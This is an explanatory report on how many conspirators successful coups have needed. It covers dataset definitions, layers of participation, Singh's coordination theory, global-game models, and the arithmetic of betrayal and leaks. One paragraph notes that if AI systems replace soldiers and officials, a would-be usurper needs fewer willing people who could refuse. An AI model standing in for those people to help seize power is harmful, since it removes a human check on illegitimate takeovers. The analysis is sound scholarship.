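# How Many Conspirators Successful Coups Have Needed

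## What counts as a coup and who counts as a conspirator

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting ruler. Coups have happened in every region of the world, most often in Africa and the Americas, and most have been bloodless. The number of conspirators a successful coup needs depends on who is counted. A dozen officers may plan a coup in secret, a few hundred soldiers may carry it out overnight, and an army of many thousands may accept the result in the morning without having taken part. The same coup can look like the work of a clique or the decision of a whole army, depending on which of these groups the count includes.

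A useful count of conspirators requires first defining which events are coups and which of the people involved are conspirators. Political scientists have worked for decades on defining coups but have put much less effort into defining conspirators.

### Who may carry out a coup

Many later datasets build on a definition from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, a 2011 paper by the political scientists Powell and Thyne. It defines a coup as an "illegal and overt" attempt to remove the sitting executive, made by soldiers or by other elites who belong to the state. Because the attempt must be illegal, a general who publicly advises a prime minister to resign, as one did in Thailand in 2008, has not attempted a coup. Because it must be overt, the definition excludes plots that the police break up before anyone moves, as well as rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify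 repression. Because the perpetrators must come from inside the state, it also excludes invasions and attacks by rebel armies.

Powell and Thyne count the 1953 overthrow of Iran's government as a coup because Iranians carried it out, though they think it was unlikely to have happened without the CIA. This test is sensible for deciding whether an event was a coup but poor for counting planners, since a foreign intelligence officer who helps draw up the plan knows as much as the colonel who carries it out.

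Earlier definitions of a coup differ most on who can be a perpetrator. Powell and Thyne compared 14 earlier studies. Samuel Finer counted only "the armed forces", and half of the 14 took roughly that view. Gavin Kennedy required "regular armed troops". Others were broader. Gregor Ferguson included politicians and mercenaries as well as soldiers, Charles Taylor and David Jodice included "groups, cliques, cabals, parties and factions", and Erika Moreno and her co-authors included the ruler himself. If 200 soldiers and 50 party activists stormed a presidential palace together, a researcher would count 200 perpetrators under Finer's definition and 250 under Ferguson's. Either count could include people who did not plan the coup.

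Powell and Thyne took a middle course and counted any elite who belongs to the state, civilian or military. They included civilians because civilians in government often start a coup attempt alone, and the army decides later whether it will succeed. In Senegal in 1962, the prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led an attempt that failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Counting only military coups would have excluded such cases and tilted the sample towards successes. Some later researchers accept that bias because they want to study soldiers. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, count only attempts by officers of the regular armed forces. The coding rules behind *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, a study of authoritarian rulers, require at least one plotter to be a serving member of the military or security forces.

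Several definitions of a coup limit the size of the group involved. Among those compiled by Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022) in *Forum*, Rosemary O'Kane's refers to a "small constitutional group" and Patrick McGowan's to a "relatively small group", while others rule out mass participation. If a researcher starts from such a definition and then reports that coups involve few people, her finding follows from the definition. Powell and Thyne's definition sets no maximum, though it also excludes movements carried out by the masses. Size limits are more likely to distort estimates of total participation than estimates of the number of planners, because a coup involving thousands of soldiers can have either a small or a large group of planners.

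### When a coup has succeeded

Powell and Thyne call an attempt successful if the perpetrators "seize and hold power for at least seven days". They took the one-week threshold from earlier work by William Thompson and concede that it is "somewhat arbitrary". But it clearly classifies as failures cases like the Soviet Union in 1991, where the plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

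O'Kane instead asked whether the conspirators installed a government of their own choosing. Powell and Thyne thought this test was stronger in theory but unworkable in practice, because it requires knowing what the conspirators wanted, and coup leaders nearly always claim to want democracy. The men who took power in Mauritania in 2005 held elections and barred members of the military from standing, so it is hard to say whether their coup succeeded under O'Kane's test.

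Albrecht and colleagues instead require ten days, so that domestic politics and foreign reactions have time to play out. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* requires only that the leader lost power during the event. The choice affects how many people a successful coup appears to need. A single company might hold a palace for an afternoon without help. To hold a country for a week, the new rulers need garrison commanders to stay put and officials to keep coming to work, so a coup that meets the seven-day rule has had some cooperation from people who had no part in the plan.

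### Revolutions, mutinies, assassinations and self-coups

A revolution, like a coup, can remove a ruler illegally, but large numbers of ordinary people carry it out. Protest can also topple a ruler without a coup. Syngman Rhee resigned in South Korea in 1960 after thousands of students rioted against his government, but nobody inside the state had tried to seize power. Counting those students as conspirators would make any average meaningless.

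In a mutiny, soldiers or police defy their superiors without trying to seize the government. Powell and Thyne give the example of Nepalese police who rose against their officers over bad food rations but never challenged the prime minister. Albrecht and colleagues distinguish mutinies from coups by motive, since mutineers typically act against senior officers while coup plotters want political power.

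Killing a ruler is sometimes part of a coup, as with the death of King Faisal II of Iraq in 1958. Powell and Thyne include an assassination only if the killer came from inside the state and there is evidence of both a wider conspiracy and an attempt to take over the government. Their data therefore exclude lone assassins, however senior, so a coup by assassination involves at least two people by definition.

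In a self-coup (or autogolpe), a sitting ruler illegally seizes extra power, for example by closing the legislature, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. The oldest scholarly use of "coup", by Gabriel Naudé in 1639, was closer to this meaning than to the modern one. He applied the word to bold and lawless acts by princes in defence of their own states. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their list because the sitting executive was the perpetrator, not the target. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, has since compiled a separate database of such cases, limited to rapid and illegal seizures of power by national leaders who want to weaken the institutions that restrain them.

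The boundaries of a self-coup are less clear than those of an ordinary coup. Erica De Bruin, a contributor to the 2022 forum, points out that a ruler can sometimes gain new powers through quasi-legal manoeuvres without breaking the law. She also asks whether an attack on a legislature requires soldiers to close the building, or whether frightening members into voting a certain way is enough. The forum's contributors also disagreed about the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021. Drew Kinney called it a civilian-led coup attempt because its aim was to settle who would hold executive power. Powell and Salah Ben Hammou replied in effect that the usual definitions require an attack on the incumbent, and the crowd supported the incumbent, Donald Trump.

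A ruler who stages a self-coup can give orders to the army and the ministries from the start, while outside plotters in an ordinary coup must first recruit people who can give such orders. Pooling headcounts from the two would mix groups that began with very different resources.

### Four layers of participation

Once an event passes these tests, this report uses four terms to distinguish the people involved by what they knew and when they acted. The plotting core is the people who knew the aim of the coup and helped plan it before it began. The opening force is the soldiers and police whom the plotters send out in the first hours, whether or not they know the purpose. Later joiners are the units, commanders and officials who side with the coup only after it has begun. Passive acceptance means neither helping nor resisting, which often lets a coup succeed. Each person counts once, so a captain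 who helps plan the coup and then leads his company to the radio station belongs only to the plotting core.

Dia's attempt in Senegal shows why later joiners need a category of their own. He had enough people to start, but too few came over afterwards. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who has written a book on military coups, treats this stage as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarises his argument in those terms, and a review in Australian Outlook describes how officers who do not want to end up on the losing side join whichever side they expect to win. They decide after the plot, in response to it, so counting them as conspirators would be a mistake.

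The rules for *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* make a similar distinction. An attempt led by people who had already broken with the regime can still count as a coup if they used serving soldiers to plan or execute it, but not if serving units joined only after it had begun.

The opening force is the hardest group to count because its members are armed and visibly present at the scene, which makes them easy to mistake for conspirators. Many may have been obeying what they took for an ordinary order, without deciding to overthrow anybody. The plotters did not have to persuade these soldiers or trust them with the secret, and the soldiers could not refuse to join a coup they did not know was happening. Including them in the plotting core would overstate both how many people were willing to take part and how many could have given the plot away.

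Turkish courts had to decide who had knowingly taken part in the failed coup of July 2016. One court acquitted 23 conscripts whose commanders had sent them to help seize the Istanbul governor's office, finding that they had no intent to commit the crime, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Istanbul court acquits 23 conscripts present during July 2016 coup attempt*. The Supreme Court of Appeals overturned the life sentences of 14 privates, ruling that they had to obey their commanders and had stopped doing so once they realised, late, that they were part of a coup, as the advocacy group Stockholm Center for Freedom reported in *Turkey's top appeals court overturns prison sentences of privates in 2016 coup*. The group's *Military cadets did not know a coup attempt was unfolding* reports that cadets testified their superiors had told them there was a terrorist attack, and that 66 of them were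 freed after six years in prison to await a retrial.

These cases do not show what share of the opening force did not know its purpose. Every defendant had a strong reason to plead ignorance, and the lower courts at first gave the privates and the cadets life sentences. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that an Istanbul court released 758 of 989 detained conscripts, but the judge's reasons were that detention was unnecessary and that they were unlikely to flee, which leaves open what they had known. The rulings do establish that soldiers can take part in the first hours of a coup attempt without having joined a conspiracy. Soldiers can also drop out of the opening force partway through, when they find out what it is for, as the 14 privates did.

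### An invented army of 10,000

Simple numbers make the layers easier to hold in mind. The army below is invented, and its figures are not estimates of anything.

| Layer | People | When they learn the aim | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting core | 12 | Weeks before | Plan the coup and give the first orders |
| Opening force, informed | 28 | That night, just before moving | Lead the troops in the capital |
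| Opening force, uninformed | 260 | Some hours after moving | Obey, believing there is a terrorist alert |
| Later joiners | 1,500 | The next morning | Declare for the new rulers |
| Passive acceptance | 8,000 | The next morning | Stay in barracks |
| Resisters | 200 | That night or the next morning | Defend the old government |

The plotting core is 12 people, or 0.12 per cent of this army. Forty people knew the aim before the first vehicle moved, and 300 acted in the first hours. By the next day 1,800 had actively helped, and 9,800 had at least not resisted. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the number of people "behind" the coup, though the largest is more than 800 times the smallest.

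The 12 were enough to conspire, but they succeeded only because of what people in the other layers did. If the 260 had learned the truth early and gone home, 40 people would have been left to hold the capital. If one in ten of the 8,000 had resisted that first morning, the plotters' 300 would have faced 1,000 opponents before any unit came over to them. The number of people the coup needed therefore includes more than its planners, and evidence on the planners alone cannot settle how many others had to go along.

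It also matters who the 12 are. Singh sorts challengers into three tiers by rank. The top tier is usually generals, the middle is the majors and colonels who run the fighting units, and the bottom is captains and below, including enlisted men. Twelve generals could reach most of the invented army by giving orders, while twelve sergeants would have to persuade or deceive nearly everyone outside their own platoons. Albrecht and colleagues instead classify coups by whether the leaders already belonged to the political elite. They count Egypt's 1952 coup as the work of outsiders because Colonel Nasser led it, although a general took part. On their measure, attempts by officers inside the elite succeed much more often than those by officers outside it, so two plotting cores of the same size can have very different prospects.

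People who study artificial intelligence have begun to care about this count. The 288 soldiers in the invented army's opening force could refuse to take part, and so could the officials who keep a government running afterwards. If machines can do their work, a usurper needs fewer willing people, and fewer people are in a position to refuse. Judging how large that change would be requires knowing how many willing people a seizure of power needed before advanced AI.

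## Coordination models of why a few can be enough

The 12 planners in the invented army had spoken beforehand to hardly any of the thousands who helped them or stayed out of the way. Several political scientists and economists explain that real plotters can do the same because officers act on what they believe other officers will do. Their models explain how a small core of plotters can end up leading an enormous coalition, but they explain much less about how small that core can be.

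### Battle, election or coordination game

Singh set out the best-known theory of this kind in *Seizing Power* (2014). He drew on 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups and on a list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. The list includes only attempts in which some part of the army, police or security forces took part. According to the definitions quoted in Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), Singh counts a coup as successful only if it passes the one-week test that Powell and Thyne use and the new government is "substantively different".

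Singh contrasts his own view of coups with two older ones. One treats a coup as a battle, and its best-known advocate is Edward Luttwak, author of *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*. Orbach (2017) explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that, for Luttwak, secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactical skill decide the outcome, and the more competent side usually wins. On this view, a few people can be enough because they only have to beat whoever is defending the government at the time. Luttwak thought coups were nearly impossible to predict because they depend on the ambitions of "a few strategically well placed individuals" (quoted in Anderson).

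The other model treats a coup as an election in which only officers vote. Each commander backs the side whose cause he prefers. Orbach heard a historian describe the July 1944 plot against Hitler as Nazi Germany's last ballot, "held only among the generals", almost all of whom voted for Hitler. In this model, a dozen plotters can win only if most officers already agree with them, so the plot's size matters less than existing sympathy for it.

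Singh rejects the view of coups as battles because both sides belong to the same army and want to govern the country, so they have good reason not to wreck it. They avoid using full force, and the side that seems to be losing usually surrenders or flees. Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist at Rutgers, notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that this helps explain why coups tend to be nearly bloodless. Officers told Singh they would not sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause or start a firefight with fellow soldiers.

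His case against the election picture also rests on the interviews with officers in Ghana who had been on the rebel and government sides of several coups. Most said their own politics had little to do with which side they chose. Self-interest and responsibility for their men both pushed them towards whichever side looked likely to win.

That is why Singh treats a coup as a coordination game. An officer who dislikes the plotters may still join them because he expects his colleagues to, and his joining gives the next officer one more reason to follow. A false claim to be in control can become true this way. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said that plotters usually announce that they are in control prematurely, and that they do it "to create self-fulfilling expectations".

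### Why the core and the coalition come apart

Singh's formal model is the "battle of the sexes", a textbook game in which two people want to end up in the same place but disagree about where. In a version with two officers and invented payoffs, one officer prefers the government and the other prefers the rebels. Each gets 2 if both end up on the side he prefers, 1 if both end up on the other side, and 0 if they split, because a split means fighting each other.

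Let p be the probability an officer assigns to his colleague joining the coup. The officer who prefers the government has an expected payoff of p from joining and 2 × (1 − p) from staying loyal, so he joins if p is above two thirds. The officer who prefers the rebels has an expected payoff of 2p from joining and 1 − p from staying loyal, so he joins if p is above one third. Both therefore stay loyal if each thinks the other is very unlikely to join, and both join, even the one who prefers the government, if each thinks the other is very likely to. Their political preferences affect their choices only when p is between one third and two thirds.

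The plotters therefore need each officer to believe that enough of the others will go along, whether or not most officers think the coup is right. Twelve plotters could bring in thousands if the rest of the army believes they lead a united force, while a thousand could bring in nobody if they appear to be an isolated faction. Coups with higher-ranking leaders are more likely to succeed, and Singh's explanation is that officers find it easier to believe that a general speaks for the army. But the support of many senior officers does not guarantee success, and the 1991 coup in the Soviet Union collapsed despite having it.

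An army that has gone over to a coup thus offers little evidence about how many people planned it.

### A model with a number for the regime

An army has far more than two officers, and each has only a rough idea of how strong the government is. Economists study such cases with global games, which are coordination games where each player sees a slightly different, imperfect signal of the true situation. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced these games in 1993. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) adapts them so that they can be fitted to records of actual coups.

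In one coordination model, many potential participants decide simultaneously whether to join a coup. The coup succeeds if the share who join, A, is at least as large as the regime's strength, θ. A regime with θ = 0.3 falls if 30 per cent or more join. If θ is zero or less, the regime falls even if nobody joins, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everybody does.

In Baker and colleagues' model, someone who joins a coup gains b if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, so b measures the gain from success relative to the loss from failure. People who stay out neither gain nor lose anything, whichever side wins.

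If everyone knew θ exactly, the model could not predict the outcome for any value between 0 and 1. Joining would be each person's best choice if they expected everyone else to join, and staying out would be best if they expected nobody to join, so both outcomes would be stable. Private errors in what people see remove this ambiguity. Each person then joins if the regime looks weaker than some cutoff, and if the errors are small enough, there is only one cutoff that people would choose to use when everyone else uses it.

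An officer whose reading of the regime falls exactly on the cutoff must be indifferent between joining and staying out. If P is his estimate of the chance of success, then P × b = (1 − P) × 1, so P = 1/(1 + b). He needs a one-in-two chance of success if b = 1, but only one in four if b = 3.

The next step is to work out what odds he actually sees when the readings are almost perfect. He knows that his colleagues have readings very close to his own, but he has no idea whether his is among the highest or the lowest. The share of colleagues with lower readings, who will join, could therefore be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Call the strongest regime that would fall θ*. The coup succeeds if the share joining is at least θ*, and the chance that a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 is at least θ* is 1 − θ*. This must equal the odds he needs:

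1 − θ* = 1/(1 + b), which gives θ* = b/(1 + b).

With b = 1 the cutoff is 0.5, so a regime falls if half or fewer of the potential participants could bring it down. With b = 3 the cutoff is 0.75. Participation is all or nothing because everyone sees nearly the same thing. If b = 1 and θ = 0.3, everybody joins, although 30 per cent would be enough. If θ = 0.6 with the same b, nobody joins, although 60 per cent could overthrow the regime and all of them would gain by it.

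### Adding noise

All-or-nothing participation is unrealistic, and it disappears when people see the regime less clearly. Baker and colleagues let regime strength vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1, and let each person's reading vary around the true strength with a standard deviation σ. With b = 1, an average strength of 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the cutoff is still 0.5. An officer at the cutoff needs even odds of success, and the average strength is also 0.5, so it doesn't shift the cutoff up or down.

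People now join if their own reading is below 0.5. The share who join is Φ((0.5 − θ)/0.5), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. At θ = 0.3, the share is Φ(0.4), or about 66 per cent, well over the 30 per cent needed, and the coup succeeds. At θ = 0.7, about 34 per cent join, less than half of the 70 per cent needed, and the coup fails.

| Regime strength θ | Share joining, near-perfect information | Share joining, σ = 0.5 | Result |
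|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 79% | Coup succeeds |
| 0.3 | 100% | 66% | Coup succeeds |
| 0.45 | 100% | 54% | Coup succeeds |
| 0.55 | 0% | 46% | Coup fails |
| 0.7 | 0% | 34% | Coup fails |
| 0.9 | 0% | 21% | Coup fails |

With noise, a coup can attract a large following and still lose. The 46 per cent who join against a regime of strength 0.55 would have brought down a regime of strength 0.3. The stakes also matter. If b rises to 3 while everything else stays the same, the cutoff rises to about 0.82. Some 88 per cent then join against the regime of strength 0.7, and the coup, which had failed when only a third joined, succeeds.

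### What the share counts

A is the share of people who join, and no term in the equations represents a plotting core. The participants are all alike and decide at the same time, and a coup attempt begins whenever the prize is worth having. If the 10,000 soldiers of the invented army were the potential participants, a share of 66 per cent would mean 6,600 joiners, and the model would give the same figure whether 12 or 200 people had drawn up the plan.

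The number of people a given share represents also depends on who counts as a potential participant. Baker and colleagues call the players citizens but add that they could equally be military officers, political elites or an organised opposition. Two thirds of 60 garrison commanders is 40 people, while two thirds of a 10,000-man army is more than 6,600.

The model does not represent passive acceptance directly either, since people can only join or stay out. Passive acceptance has to enter through θ, which is low for a government whose soldiers would stay in barracks and watch, because a small share of active joiners can topple it. The model can therefore accommodate a coup in which 9,800 people did not resist and only 1,800 helped.

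Baker and colleagues fitted the model to coup records from 1950 to 2021. They estimated σ at about 1.0 when they used no information about the countries and typically at about 1.75 when they did, which is two to three and a half times the noise in the example above. These estimates suggest that participants judge the strength of regimes quite badly. However, the estimates rest on rough labels because the records do not include the number of participants. The researchers assumed that fewer than 10 per cent joined in coups labelled conspiracies and more than 90 per cent in those labelled popular.

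Surprisingly, governments that had taken more steps to protect themselves against coups were estimated to be weaker. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments take such steps because they are already vulnerable. This is plausible, but if so, the estimated regime strengths cannot show whether the precautions work.

Most direct tests of global games have been laboratory experiments, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not encouraging. In 2024 Heinemann found only limited support for the theory's prediction of which outcome people settle on. In 2021 Helland and co-authors found that a simpler account, k-level reasoning, often fits behaviour better. In that account people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do, whereas in a global game they follow the chain of reasoning to its end.

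The difference changes the predicted cutoff. Suppose that information is almost perfect and that half of the least thoughtful players join, at random. A player who thinks one step ahead expects half the others to join, and joins if θ is below 0.5. A player who thinks two steps ahead expects everyone else to use that rule, and so uses it too. The cutoff is 0.5 however large the prize, while the global game gives 0.75 when b = 3. In both accounts people act on what they expect others to do, so Singh's main idea holds in either case. The formula b/(1 + b) is less well supported, and it would be a mistake to use it to forecast how many officers will join a real coup.

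### Weight instead of heads

Baker and colleagues give every participant the same weight, but members of an army differ in influence. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models a coup as a coordination problem among elites whose influence comes from arms, command and proximity. In this model, people who have none of these add nothing, however many of them there are.

Suppose an army has 200 officers, and the five who command the units around the capital hold 60 per cent of the total weight. If only those five join, the coup has a weighted share of 0.6, enough to overthrow a regime of strength 0.5, although they make up 2.5 per cent of the officers. A few people can be enough in Capozza's theory because they already hold most of the weight, whereas in Singh's they are enough because thousands of others expect them to win.

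Capozza's claim that extra numbers add nothing is safest for further recruits to the plot who bring no troops, authority or position near the seat of power. A colonel's weight depends on his battalion obeying him, and he loses most of it if his soldiers stay in their barracks. The count of people with weight can be small only because it leaves out the soldiers who obey them.

Capozza, unlike Baker and colleagues, also lets the plotters choose when to act. "Coups are launched, not drawn", he writes, meaning that a plotting core moves as soon as its prospects justify "the risk of hanging". As for the officer at the cutoff, with a gain of b and a loss of 1, an attempt becomes worthwhile once the chance of success reaches 1/(1 + b). Plotters who act at that moment will succeed about half the time if b = 1 and about a quarter of the time if b = 3.

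He concludes that the success rate of past coups reflects how the plotters balanced risk and reward, and reveals little about the governments they attacked. This would explain why about half of all attempts succeed and why that proportion has hardly changed while attempts have become much rarer. The records that Baker and colleagues used fit this pattern, with a success in 376 of the 839 country-years that had an attempt (45 per cent) and no great change over time. Other explanations would also fit, since governments and plotters might have become more capable at a similar pace. In the model of Baker and colleagues, plotters decide whether to attempt a coup based only on whether the prize is worth having, so the strength of the regime does not affect their decision.

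If Capozza is right, the plotters of every successful coup in the records chose when to act. A dozen officers who seized power had probably waited for a government that a dozen could overthrow. Their success would be poor evidence of what they could have done a year earlier, or of what a dozen officers could do against a government chosen at random.

His model also explains why undecided officers do not wait to see who wins. The model of Baker and colleagues has no penalty for waiting, but in practice the winners often purge those who failed to support them. Suppose an officer who stays out of a successful coup loses c. The officer then does at least as well by joining if P × (b + c) is at least 1 − P, and the cutoff becomes (b + c)/(1 + b + c). Fear of a purge therefore raises the cutoff just as a bigger prize would. With b = 1 and c = 2, the cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

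Capozza argues that this works only up to a point. Purges hurt those who carry them out, and officers will not want to join a junta so vindictive that its own supporters have reason to fear it. At the extreme, coups stop altogether because the state is no longer worth taking. He similarly argues that selective terror protects sitting rulers but indiscriminate terror brings them down.

### Past coups and public protests

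Whether an officer expects his colleagues to join a coup depends partly on what they all already know. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) proposes a theory in which many officers each want to join a coup only if others do. In this theory, once a regime has survived an attempt, everyone knows that it is fairly strong. Officers may then hold back no matter how unhappy they become, because each expects nobody else to rebel.

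The global game helps explain why. It has a single equilibrium partly because the regime might turn out to be so weak that joining is worthwhile whatever the others do, and that possibility is enough to undermine an agreement not to join. A regime that has already defeated a coup is not that weak, and this is common knowledge. A core of plotters that follows a failed coup could therefore face quite different prospects from an earlier core of the same size and skill.

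Protests can help elites coordinate a coup. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, model elites who are considering a coup while citizens are considering protest. A large protest combines what many citizens know about the leadership into one signal that all the elites can see. Elites "overreact" to it, in Casper and Tyson's word, because it is public. An officer who sees a large crowd learns that the ruler is unpopular and that every other officer has seen the same crowd.

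Singh's doubts about social media rest on the same distinction. He told On the Media that Twitter passes information on quickly but "spreads it privately", so readers cannot tell who else has seen it. People outside a conspiracy can therefore change how many people join it without ever having heard of it.

### How well Singh's theory stands up

Orbach, a historian who has written about the plots against Hitler and the rebellious officers of imperial Japan, considers coordination theory useful and broadly right, but he thinks Singh takes it too far. Seven of the eight case studies in Singh's book come from Ghana, and the other is the Soviet coup of 1991. The book's wider list of coups starts in 1950, so it leaves out those of interwar Europe and warlord China and gives Africa and Latin America a large share of the cases.

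This matters because Ghana had many coups. Officers who have lived through several may well try to back the winner of the next one, while officers who have never seen one may think first about whether it is legal. Anderson similarly argues that countries where bloodless coups are normal need a different analysis from a country such as Chile, where Pinochet's coup against Allende was a complete break with legitimacy. He would consider the social setting before the game theory.

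Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, points out that the statistical evidence relies on only two correlates of success, the rank of the plotters and the outcomes of past coups. Generals may do better because officers find them credible, as Singh believes, or because they command more soldiers, as the view of coups as battles would predict. Capozza writes in his abstract that success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower, which would count against the second explanation. Rabinowitz has doubts about the other correlate, arguing that officers might blame earlier failures on incompetent plotters if they respect the new leader.

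Orbach's most interesting objection is to Singh's view that ideology has little effect on whether coups succeed. In July 1944 both the German plotters and their opponents believed the coup could work only if Hitler was dead, because ordinary soldiers admired him too much to follow even senior officers against him. In the first hours many officers accepted the plotters' assurance that the whole army was with them. After Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even supporters began to desert, although the plotters still claimed universal support.

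In Japan in February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers in seizing much of central Tokyo and killing several leaders. On the first day the senior generals seemed divided, and some waverers were starting to think the rebels would win. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the generals to put the rising down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Because officers regarded him as divine, nobody influential could support the rebels after that, and the soldiers deserted. The emperor and his civilian courtiers had decided the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with Singh's view that civilians hardly count unless they have strong influence over officers.

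These cases weaken Singh's conclusion about ideology more than his theory. An officer can ignore his own politics and still care a great deal about everyone else's. In the two-officer game, a shared ideology would work by changing p. If every German officer knew that the troops would not turn on a living Hitler, each had to put the chance of others joining near zero, and the plotters' assurances could not raise it. Singh's interviews in Ghana were about whether officers followed their own beliefs, so they don't rule this out.

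Some officers, however, seem to stay loyal whatever they expect the others to do, so the coordination model does not describe them. Rabinowitz's example is a failed attempt in Ghana in 1967. Singh thinks it came close to success because the plotters controlled the flow of information and left senior officers too uncertain to oppose them. But by Singh's own account, it ended when the plotters ran into mid-level officers loyal to the government, who arrested them. Rabinowitz concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging. A few such officers in the right places can stop a coup.

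Turkey's failed coup of 2016, which came after Singh's book, seems at first to test his theory directly. Orbach notes that the plotters did what the theory would recommend by claiming on a national television station that they had already won. But President Erdoğan was still alive and answered through an aide's iPhone, angry crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that in a country with many channels, one broadcast can no longer settle expectations about who will win, and that Singh was too quick to dismiss street protest. Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey: How the Coup Failed*, instead stress the ruling party's resources and its control over conventional and social media, which helped it mobilise supporters that night.

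In the On the Media interview, Singh replied that the broadcast lacked credibility because a newsreader delivered an anonymous statement and no general appeared. He had made a similar argument before, blaming a muddled message for the failure of Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela. But if every failed broadcast is taken as proof that the message was poor, no broadcast could count against the theory. A fair test would need someone to judge the message's credibility before the outcome was known, but historians usually write about coups after they know who won.

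## How the risk of betrayal limits the size of a plot

The coordination models set no upper limit on the size of a plotting core, but real plotters have a reason to keep it small, because anyone they approach can report them. Each recruit may bring a battalion or the authority of high rank, but also raises the chance that the government hears of the plot before the coup begins. *Optimal Size of Rebellions* (Zhou 2021) formally models this trade-off for a rebel leader recruiting supporters.

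### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

In the simplest version of the argument, the plotters approach n people, each of whom independently reports the plot with probability r. The first stays silent with probability 1 − r, the first two both stay silent with probability (1 − r) × (1 − r), and the plot stays secret with probability (1 − r)^n.

If each person in a plot has a 10 per cent chance of betraying it, independently of the others, a plot of 3 people stays secret 73 per cent of the time. That falls to 28 per cent for 12 people and 0.5 per cent for 50. Nobody has measured the chance of betrayal for coups, so these figures are only illustrations.

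| Chance that each person reports | 3 people | 12 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 10% | 73% | 28% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 34% | 1.4% | Almost zero |

At r = 0.1, each additional person reduces the plot's remaining chance of secrecy by a tenth. Suppose 12 plotters would win 40 per cent of the time if they got to act. They have a 28 per cent chance of staying secret until then, so their overall chance of success is about 11.3 per cent. Adding a thirteenth member who raises the 40 per cent to 42 lowers the overall chance to 10.7 per cent. If the thirteenth member is instead a garrison commander who raises the 40 per cent to 60, the overall chance rises to 15.3 per cent. The formula therefore predicts small cores whose members each contribute a lot, which fits Capozza's view that only people with arms, command or proximity to the ruler add anything.

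In the formula, n is the number of people who hear of the plot, including those who neither join nor report it. If half the people approached decline and keep quiet, plotters must approach 24 people to recruit a core of 12, and the chance of secrecy falls from 28 to 8 per cent. Counting only a plot's members therefore underestimates the risk they ran.

### Loyalty, punishment and shared doubts

Plotters first approach the people they trust most, so r is lowest for the first few recruits and rises as close friends run out. This makes small plots safer. If r is 0.01 for each of the first three people and 0.1 for each of the next nine, a plot of 12 stays secret 38 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent if r is 0.1 for everyone. But a shortage of loyal people can limit large plots more tightly than a constant r would. If the plotters can reach 50 only by recruiting 38 more people with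 an r of 0.2, the chance of staying secret falls below one in 10,000, compared with about one in 200 if r is 0.1 for everyone.

What a person stands to gain or lose by talking also affects r. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* quotes the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain much by defecting. Coup plots look highly defectible, since a threatened ruler can protect and promote an informer. However, an officer who informs on a plot that succeeds anyway has made dangerous enemies. His decision to report therefore depends partly on whether he expects the coup to succeed, just as his decision to join does.

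Governments can change these incentives through their choice of whom to punish. In Zhou's model, a regime can use targeted punishment, which falls only on the rebels, or collective punishment, which also falls on people who knew of the rebellion and did not report it. Collective punishment makes it dangerous to stay silent and can produce a smaller rebel group. But it also pushes people who have heard of the plot towards joining it, which reduces the regime's chance of survival. Zhou finds that collective punishment works better against rebels who want material rewards, while targeted punishment works better against ordinary citizens who want different policies.

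The assumption that people decide independently whether to report a plot matters more than any of this. Officers in one army hear the same news and share many grievances, so they may tend to make the same choice. Suppose that half the time the ruler is so unpopular that nobody would report a plot, and the rest of the time each person reports with probability 0.2. The average probability is still 0.1, but a plot of 12 now stays secret 53 per cent of the time. A plot of 50 stays secret 50 per cent of the time, which is about a hundred times as often as the simple formula predicts. A large plot may therefore stay secret more because of conditions in the army than because of its members' character.

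### Leak rates from exposed scandals

The formula also ignores time, although a secret is harder to keep for ten years than for a week. Grimes (2016) added time to the calculation in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to test whether enormous conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could have stayed hidden.

In his model each of N conspirators has a probability p of leaking the secret in any given year, by accident or on purpose, and one leak is enough to end the conspiracy. The chance that at least one person leaks in a year is

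φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is the earlier formula turned round. Grimes treats φ as the average number of fatal leaks per year, so that the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt).

If each of 1,000 conspirators has a 4 in a million chance of exposing the plot each year, the chance of exposure is about 0.4 per cent in one year and about 4 per cent within ten years.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin had become available; and misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved for p.

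| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

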